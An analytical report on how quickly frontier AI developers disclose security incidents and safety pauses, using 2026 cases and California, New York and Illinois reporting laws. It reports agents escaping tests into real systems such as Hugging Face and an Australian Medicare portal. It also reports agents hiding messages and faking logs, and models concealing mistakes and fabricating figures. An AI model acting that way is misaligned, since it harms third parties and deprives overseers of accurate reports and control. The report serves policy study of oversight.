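# Deadlines for Disclosing AI Security Incidents and Safety Pauses

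## What would a duty to disclose on time consist of?

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell someone outside an organisation about an event that the organisation could otherwise keep to itself. Airlines, hospitals, banks and companies that hold personal data have long had such duties. The newest candidates are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People disagree about which events these developers should have to disclose, to whom, and how soon. How soon they must disclose depends on several choices besides the number of hours allowed.

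### What can happen inside a developer

Developers produce a frontier model through a training run. Over weeks or months, software running on a very large number of chips adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. An evaluation is a test of the model during or after the training run. Some evaluations resemble written exams. Others test the model as an agent, meaning that software connects it to tools such as a web browser and lets it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Internal use is when the company's own staff use a model, for instance to write code, before it is released to customers or without it ever being released.

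Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. A mishap in training or testing usually leaves no trace that a journalist or customer could find, so the developer is often the only one who can report it.

A duty to disclose on time would cover three kinds of event: security breaches, control incidents and safety pauses. In a security breach, an outsider or insider gains unauthorised access to a developer's systems, data or model weights, as when an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. This definition paraphrases *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*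 (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was instructed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form and submitted applications on the real government website. A safety pause is a developer's decision to halt or delay training, testing or internal use of a model for safety or security reasons, such as stopping a training run for two weeks after a test reveals behaviour that its researchers cannot explain.

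The categories overlap. If an agent under test breaks into another firm's server, the developer has had a control incident and the other firm has had a security breach, and each may have to report it. A pause may follow either kind of incident; NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. But a company can also pause without an incident because it is worried about what its next model might be able to do. Such a pause has no victim, and its date is certain because the company chose it.

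A legal duty to disclose could also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. People who study reporting disagree about whether it should. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three developers named above, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that a mandatory trigger that is too broad could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) records that others want mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity.

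### Who could use the news

A developer can disclose to a public authority, an injured third party, its investors or everyone, and each would use the information differently.

A regulator report is a notice, usually confidential, to a public authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) describes how governments can use such reports to spot trends across many companies, warn organisations that face the same threat, and direct a response. For AI, Kolt and colleagues add that government specialists who learn of a dangerous new capability could propose further evaluations of the model. All of these uses require an office with the staff and skill to act, and the Frontier Model Forum is right to warn that a law requiring reports does not by itself create one.

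Injured third parties need to know most urgently, but they need the least detail. If an agent has altered a hospital's records, the hospital can restore them from a backup, and a firm whose passwords have leaked can change them. Both need to know what the model affected and when, but not why it acted as it did.

Investors want to know whether the event changes the company's value through a lawsuit, a stolen asset or a late product. The securities law test for this is whether the event is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Once informed, investors can sell their shares, keep them, or press the board for changes. A publicly traded company cannot fairly tell some shareholders before others, so notifying investors in practice means notifying the public.

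Finally, public disclosure reaches customers, researchers, journalists, voters and rival developers at once. Customers can stop using a product, and rivals can check their own models for the same fault. Hoefer notes that, over time, a body of reports also gives evaluators actual behaviour to test for and helps insurers judge which precautions reduce risk. Attackers read public statements too, and the technical detail is the part they can use.

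Older disclosure law already splits along these lines. The Atlantic Council's *Who’s afraid of the SEC* contrasts American state laws, which inform consumers of a data breach so that they can guard against identity theft, with most federal requirements, which inform regulators so that they can manage risk. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) concludes more generally that governments should first settle which decisions a report is supposed to drive, because those decisions determine both the deadline and the contents. This seems correct, and it implies that reports with different purposes need different deadlines, which debates about a single deadline tend to miss. For example, a warning to a victim is useful within hours even if it contains only two or three facts, while a study of trends can wait for months but needs the full account.

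### The parts of a reporting clock

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) breaks a reporting system into the events to report, the information to give about them, the parties who must or may report, and the parties who receive the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) has a longer list of seven dimensions, which includes the policy goal, enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report arrives. Neither list has a separate entry for time. Yet time has an anatomy of its own, and an invented rule makes it easier to see:

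*A developer that reasonably believes one of its agents has altered another organisation's data must notify the regulator within 72 hours, stating when this happened, which systems it affected and the likely cause. It must update the notice every 30 days until it files a final report. The police may request a delay if notice would harm an investigation.*

The trigger is the kind of event that makes the rule apply, here the alteration of someone else's data. A trigger can fail by being too broad, so that trivial reports bury the serious ones, or by being vague, as in American cybersecurity rules. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 government review, reports that agencies read terms such as "substantial loss" and "serious impact" differently and disagree about whether an event that a company is still investigating counts.

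The deadline needs a starting point, which could be the event itself, its detection, the moment when the company reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, or a formal finding that the event is material. The same government review favoured reasonable belief, with a 72-hour deadline for most cyber incidents, as the law firm Skadden reported in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). This standard spares companies from reporting every minor anomaly, but it leaves them some control over when the belief forms.

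The length of the deadline is the part of a disclosure duty that people quote. The reviewers found deadlines in American federal rules ranging from one hour to 60 days, and other rules that gave no figure and said only "promptly" or "without delay".

Whether a deadline is realistic depends on what the report must contain. Three days is enough time to report that something happened, but far too little to establish why. Financial regulators have dealt with this by asking for more information as time passes. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that works with national financial authorities, has a template called *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (2025). It makes 19 items of information essential in a bank's initial report, 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final one. According to the summary by the Bank for International Settlements, *Format for Incident Reporting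 Exchange (FIRE)*, these phases reflect how confident the bank is in its information. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar approach in the European Commission's template for AI incidents, which asks for the likely cause in the first report and the definitive root cause in the final one.

A thin first report is acceptable only if the company must update it. Under official guidance on technology outages, quoted by ClearanceJobs, companies should share "what is known, unknown, and under investigation" and revise the account often. Without a duty to update, a company could file a few cautious lines on the third day and report nothing more.

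The duty may allow exceptions for delay. SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting* reports that the grounds in the American review were risks to critical infrastructure, national security, public safety or an ongoing police investigation. A delay clause also has to settle who grants the delay, when it ends, and whether it applies only to the public statement or also to the confidential report, because leaving these points open can make the disclosure deadline ineffective.

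### An invented incident

Suppose that a developer is subject to the rule above, and that one of its agents goes astray during an evaluation.

| Date | What happens | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent alters delivery records at a medical supplier | 0 |
| 20 April | An engineer notices odd entries in the test logs | 49 |
| 11 May | Investigators conclude that the agent changed real records | 70 |
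| 14 May | The developer notifies the regulator | 73 |
| 1 June | The developer tells the supplier | 91 |
| 20 July | The developer publishes an account | 140 |

The developer has met its 72-hour deadline, but the supplier has worked from false records for 13 weeks and the public has gone 20 weeks without being told. Occurrence, detection, understanding, notice to the victim and publication fall on five separate dates. The rule limits only the time between understanding the incident and reporting it to the regulator, and that gap was already short.

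Shortening the time limit would barely help, since a 24-hour limit would bring the report to the regulator forward only from day 73 to day 71. Counting from detection would bring it forward to day 52, but the developer could have reported little then beyond some odd log entries. Counting from the event itself would make the deadline 5 March, more than six weeks before anyone at the company had noticed anything. None of these changes would get the information to the supplier sooner, because the rule contains no duty to tell the supplier. That would require a separate duty with its own deadline.

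A company may detect an incident well after it happens. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. By Hoefer's account, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Detection can be slow because it often depends on someone happening to notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

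The European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them. Sidhu and colleagues observe that "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. One remedy they mention is to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

### What each side has right

People outside a developer cannot protect themselves from a problem they do not know about. The medical supplier in the example may have excellent backups and a diligent staff, but neither helps until someone tells it that its records are false. The developer knows about the problem but has reasons to wait, such as embarrassment, a product launch, the share price or the prospect of a lawsuit. If a second developer has the same fault, the first developer's silence leaves it exposed too. On this view, a deadline is needed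 because, unlike goodwill, it binds the company when waiting is most attractive.

The company's difficulty is just as real. On 20 April the engineer has some odd log entries, which could mean that an agent has left its test environment, that an intruder is at work, or that the logging software has a bug. The people best placed to find out must also contain the damage, and now they have to write a report as well. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports" or place unrealistic burdens on those who write them. False alarms also do harm, since a supplier that shuts down its ordering system over a logging bug loses a day's deliveries for no reason.

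These two arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because they are mostly about different facts. The supplier needs to know that something may have altered its records, and roughly when. The developer could have told the supplier this on 11 May, three weeks before it did, and perhaps earlier with a warning that the finding was provisional. The developer did not yet have an explanation, but the supplier did not need one. A short first notice with later updates therefore removes much of the conflict when the recipient is a regulator or a victim. It removes less when the recipient is the public, because investors will trade on a mistaken first statement before any correction arrives. Only better monitoring would shorten the 49 days before detection, which in this example was the longest period in which the supplier could have acted but did not know to.

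## How quickly have AI companies disclosed incidents?

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic repeatedly acted on real websites and company systems when they should have stayed inside a test or training run. Most were control incidents for the developer, and several were also security breaches for others. Enough dates are public to compare how long the developers took to notice the incidents, warn the people affected and tell the public.

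| Incident | Happened | Developer detected it | Victim or government told | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents on a German programming wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
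| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic models in outside systems (four test incidents) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model filing visa forms | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | October | Anthropic |
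| Anthropic model sending police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
| Six cases in OpenAI's training and testing | From October 2025 | Within the six months before publication | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the US date for the intrusion, 18 June, which is one day earlier.

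In four of the table's eight rows, a victim, a group of researchers, a head of government or a newspaper either broke the news or prompted the developer to confirm it. The table omits incidents that are still secret, so it cannot show how long a typical incident stays secret.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

A reporting deadline does little to speed up detection, so it matters how much of each delay came before the developer knew what its agent had done. Four incidents have enough known dates to estimate this.

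| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notifying the victim | Detection to publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days at most | 2 days (OpenAI's statement) | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI |
| German wiki | Probably 28 days at most | Unknown | Probably 75 days or more | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | 29 days at least | 43 days at least | 97 days |
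| False police tip | About 2 to 3 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks | About 2 to 3 months |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion on its own and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The attack came from agents in an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents, and its investigators connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. By 21 July OpenAI had told Hugging Face and published its role. Hugging Face had therefore known about the attack for at least three days before OpenAI noticed anything unusual.

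This is the fastest disclosure in the table when counted from the alert, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, one of its teams observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled that incident did not know what the other team had seen in May, so staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. Agents were inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

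This makes it hard to say when OpenAI detected the incident. An employee noticed something in May, but the people able to stop the tests did not understand it until July. A deadline counted from reasonable belief would probably have started running on 19 or 20 July, and OpenAI would have met almost any such deadline. A duty to report near misses might have helped more, because somebody would have had to write down the May observations and pass them on, although OpenAI could have required that of its staff without a law.

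OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company already used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long this took and whether there had been earlier warnings. The August account provided all three details. OpenAI issued a brief statement within two days and an explanation five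 weeks later, which is roughly the sequence that financial regulators require of banks. It did so voluntarily, but only after the victim had gone public.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the delay was split more evenly between slow detection and slow disclosure. Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, is run by the agency Services Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

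The later dates are unusually precise because a senator asked for the correspondence and the government tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from these pages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

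If a law had required notice within 72 hours of detection, Services Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The delay mattered because the agent had got in through a real weakness in the portal, which the agency confirmed only after the email arrived. For about four weeks, OpenAI had a record of a weakness in a government system that the government did not know about. The same law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident in its logs.

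There were further delays after OpenAI notified the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in New York on the evening of 23 September (24 September in Australia). The last 14 of the 97 days between intrusion and publication came after OpenAI emailed the government, so OpenAI is not solely to blame for them.

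Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the reporting delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Both of Marles's judgements seem fair. However, OpenAI could not have been certain in August that the impact was minor, which is a reason to give an early warning even when the damage later proves small.

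OpenAI wrote on 28 September, "We also should have handled our response better" (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. By then the company had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

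That admission weakens the case for finishing an investigation before telling anyone, and so does the brevity of the email OpenAI eventually sent. OpenAI described in a few sentences what the model had reached, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. It could presumably have sent a provisional version in August.

### Misalignment as a research matter

OpenAI gave a different explanation for its silence about DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May, OpenAI agents used the site to share answers to their assigned tasks with one another, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them.

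SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network addresses first appeared on 21 June, browsing the wiki as a person would. The agents' edits stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI therefore probably knew about the edits by then, though the visits do not prove how much that person understood or whom they told. The public heard nothing until 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published what they had recovered from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the following day.

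OpenAI said it had treated the matter as research, writing that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. OpenAI had reported such behaviour in research publications and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how it performed in tests. The break-in at Hugging Face went through the ordinary security process instead, because it had compromised the security of both companies.

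OpenAI had a habit of publishing this kind of finding as research. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, discusses a publication about an OpenAI model that left its test environment to submit its work to a public programming contest. Six later record-setting entries built on that work. According to thezvi, models that escape to announce a finished task reveal themselves, but a model that escapes for some other reason may never be noticed.

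The explanation is believable as an account of the company's habits, but it is a weak reason for not telling the wiki's moderator. System cards are written for people who study models, and they don't help someone who is deleting thousands of posts and wants to know where they come from and whether they will stop. The choice of category also had a large effect on timing. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, and 76 days after its addresses first appeared on the wiki.

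OpenAI has since moved away from this position. It said misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact" this year, and that it was still notifying other parties its models had affected less significantly. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company also wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

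### Google and Anthropic

Google's case has the fewest known dates. During a test run by an outside laboratory, Gemini broke into the systems of three companies. The Indian Express reported the story in September under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Those two months could run from the test or from the day Google learned of the break-ins. Without knowing which, and when Google warned the three companies, outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to detect the break-ins or to disclose them. The delay would look much less serious if Google had warned the companies at once.

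Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic itself disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traces them to a misconfiguration that left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This account does not show how long Anthropic took to find and report the incidents.

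The October disclosures are a little more informative. Hoefer reports that the model that strayed from its practice visa form filed 20 incomplete applications with the State Department, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode, but when it first noticed is unknown. The three-month gap suggests that Anthropic either had not noticed the first batch or had noticed it but not fixed the cause. The first would be a failure of monitoring, but in the second case an early report might have prompted somebody to ask whether the problem could recur.

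The false police tip is the clearest case of slow detection. Anthropic took about two to three months to find it and less than three weeks after that to tell the Philadelphia police, who complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. A strict deadline counted from detection would have informed the police some days sooner at best. Until Anthropic told them, the police had a false lead in an unsolved killing and no way of knowing that an AI model had written the tip.

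Companies rely on the same monitoring when they report that nothing happened. At the October hearing in Australia, Anthropic said that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. How useful that finding is depends on how thorough the search was. OpenAI would also have had nothing to report about Medicare until its review reached the relevant logs.

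### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode, OpenAI published rules for itself in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They work as follows, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

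- A case that is "ready for disclosure" becomes public within six business days, or a little over a week.
- A case that needs a "minor investigation" becomes public within 12 business days, or just over two weeks.
- A case that needs a "larger investigation" takes longer. This track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. It may also withhold details for security, to meet legal obligations, or to follow responsible disclosure, the practice of giving the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it before others learn of the weakness. If colleagues overrule an employee who believes the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. The framework is meant to favour openness when an incident's significance is uncertain.

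Six reports accompanied the framework. In one, a model searched for exposed access keys online and then made up earnings figures it could not find. In others, models concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. All six involve unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Outsiders would probably never have discovered them, so these disclosures improve on a system in which the public learns mainly what victims and journalists uncover.

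The reports also show that such discoveries can come late. The earliest incident dates from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI describes all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. If "observed" means first noticed, the oldest case went unnoticed for at least four and a half months. Neither the six-day nor the twelve-day target would have shortened that delay.

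The framework gives mixed results when applied to the earlier incidents. If an employee had flagged the wiki activity on 22 June and reviewers had asked for a minor investigation, publication would have been due around 8 July, about eight weeks before the outside researchers published. But the wiki, Hugging Face and Services Australia were all third parties, and complex cases with third parties generally go to the track without a numerical target. The incidents that caused the most anger are therefore the least likely to get a fixed date. The affected organisation may need time to repair its systems, which would justify delaying publication but not delaying a warning to that organisation. The two numerical targets cover only publication, not warnings.

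A more basic objection is that OpenAI alone decides what counts as misalignment, which track a case belongs on and when an exception applies. The right to escalate does not change this, because the senior leaders who hear the appeal work for the same company and have the same reasons to wait. Fischer and Presta say that companies across the industry now decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI does not really dispute this. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", and the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

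Readers also cannot easily check whether OpenAI meets its targets. KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* describes a commitment to regular publication, but readers can't tell from a publication date alone whether a report was on time. They would also need to know when an employee flagged the case, when reviewers assigned it to a track, and whether they later moved it. The six September reports can't be used to check this because OpenAI had observed those cases before the framework existed.

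In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined OpenAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Audits could eventually show whether a company reports what it finds, but they don't commit it to reporting within a set number of days. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House said that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and its AI task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so, as Hoefer reports. "Immediately" doesn't specify when the obligation begins, though it sounds stricter than six business days.

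Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who volunteer information will face greater scrutiny than those who are less cooperative. The 2026 record already shows this problem. OpenAI's delays at Hugging Face can be criticised in detail partly because the company published a dated chronology of its own mistakes, while Google's delay is described only as "nearly two months", with no starting date.

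## What must be reported under American AI law, and by when?

American AI law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to anyone. Three states have passed laws under which frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within days, but the laws define that term so narrowly that most of the known incidents of 2026 fall outside it. Congress has passed no general equivalent.

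California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act largely along Californian lines in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026), and reporting in Illinois starts on the same date, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

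| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
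| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First anonymised summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

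### Who must report

All three laws apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The company need not have released the model, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident arose from internal use. The laws therefore cover testing and training, where most of the 2026 incidents began. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with that much computing power, so on a literal reading an incident early in a model's first training run might not count.

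All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties and some other duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report a critical safety incident, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it fails to do so.

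New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, name people whom officials can contact, and pay part of the cost of administering the law. These requirements partly address the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a reporting law does not by itself create an office able to use the reports. SB 53 does not charge developers for its administration.

### When the clock starts

California allows 12 more days to report than the other two states, but the due dates can be much further apart because the reporting periods can start at different times. Suppose that on 1 March a hospital tells a developer that an agent has apparently broken out of its limits, changed a patient's dose and injured the patient. The developer's investigators confirm this on 20 March. If the hospital's account is enough to support a reasonable belief, the report is due in New York and Illinois by 4 March.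 In California, if discovery means confirmation, it is due by 4 April.

SB 53 does not define discovery, so a court might choose an earlier date of discovery. But Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's duty as arising only once an incident has definitely taken place. Hochul had proposed the same approach and 15-day deadline for New York, but legislative leaders negotiated the faster version.

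Even under the lower standard of certainty, the developer must reasonably believe that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, not merely that something has gone badly wrong. If an event does not meet the definition, neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline starts to run.

### What the report contains and who can read it

The official form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A company could provide that in three days. The company does not have to give the cause, name the people or organisations affected, or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. All three laws allow a developer to amend its report as it learns more, but none requires it to.

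Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, object more to how little the reports must contain than to how long the deadlines are. After the Hugging Face breach, they wanted to know, among other things, when OpenAI would restart its tests and with what safeguards. They would give agencies power to investigate and to write detailed rules. They would accept a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with repairs. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have fairly relaxed deadlines. New York's new office has rulemaking power, so it may be able to ask for more than the statute lists.

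California, Illinois and New York all exempt these reports from public-records requests. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) also offers developers a confidential reporting channel through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials in California and Illinois may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's office may send them to other governmental entities. CalMatters (2025) reports that material companies call trade secrets can be blacked out, so even legislators may receive redacted copies.

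None of these laws requires the developer or the state to notify the victim, whether that is a company in Hugging Face's position or a foreign agency such as Services Australia. The closest thing to such a requirement is the 24-hour notice in life-threatening cases, but that notice goes to "an authority" such as the police, who must then decide whom to warn.

The public will get at most an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. California's first summary is due from January 2027. If it shows no reports for 2026, readers will not be able to tell whether no incident qualified or a developer failed to report one.

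Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about a worrying episode that falls short of a critical safety incident, but only if the company treats it as part of the assessment. New York's law expressly lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies, but the equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports and not the summaries, so those states may not be able to share them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the federal government is usually better placed than a state to deal with a threat to national security.

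### What happens to a company that stays silent

Only the state attorney general can sue for a missed report. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold and far less for the leading developers. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to reveal something very embarrassing, but a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

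Another provision in each law could prove more useful. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. (Illinois starts this requirement in 2028.) The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a company that breaks its own framework faces the same fines as one that fails to report. Kodama and Chen describe the commitments in these documents as legally binding. If OpenAI moved the six-day and twelve-day targets from its voluntary misalignment policy into its frontier framework, California could presumably enforce them. However, the prospect of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less.

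### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition has the same four categories in all three laws, and an event needs to fit only one of them.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, altering them or copying them out is reportable under this category only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The **catastrophe** category covers harm resulting from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would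 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The authorities will probably have learned of the disaster from another source by the time this category clearly applies.

**Loss of control** must be reported when a developer or user loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. The laws do not define loss of control. One injured person is enough, so this category could cover events that would not otherwise make the news, such as an agent harming a single patient.

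**Deception** is reportable if a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the behaviour occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is reportable even if no one was hurt.

The list does not include safety pauses, or near misses as such. A developer that stopped a training run because of an alarming test result would have to report only if the result itself met the definition.

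### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The first three categories are easy to rule out because nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. They don't apply even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which is the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the catastrophe category describes, and many people would say that OpenAI had lost control of the agents. Whether the remaining category, deception, applies depends on three separate questions.

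The first is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local has since reported that, according to METR's August investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is hard to see as anything but deception, but one would still need to know whether the agents did it to evade OpenAI's monitoring.

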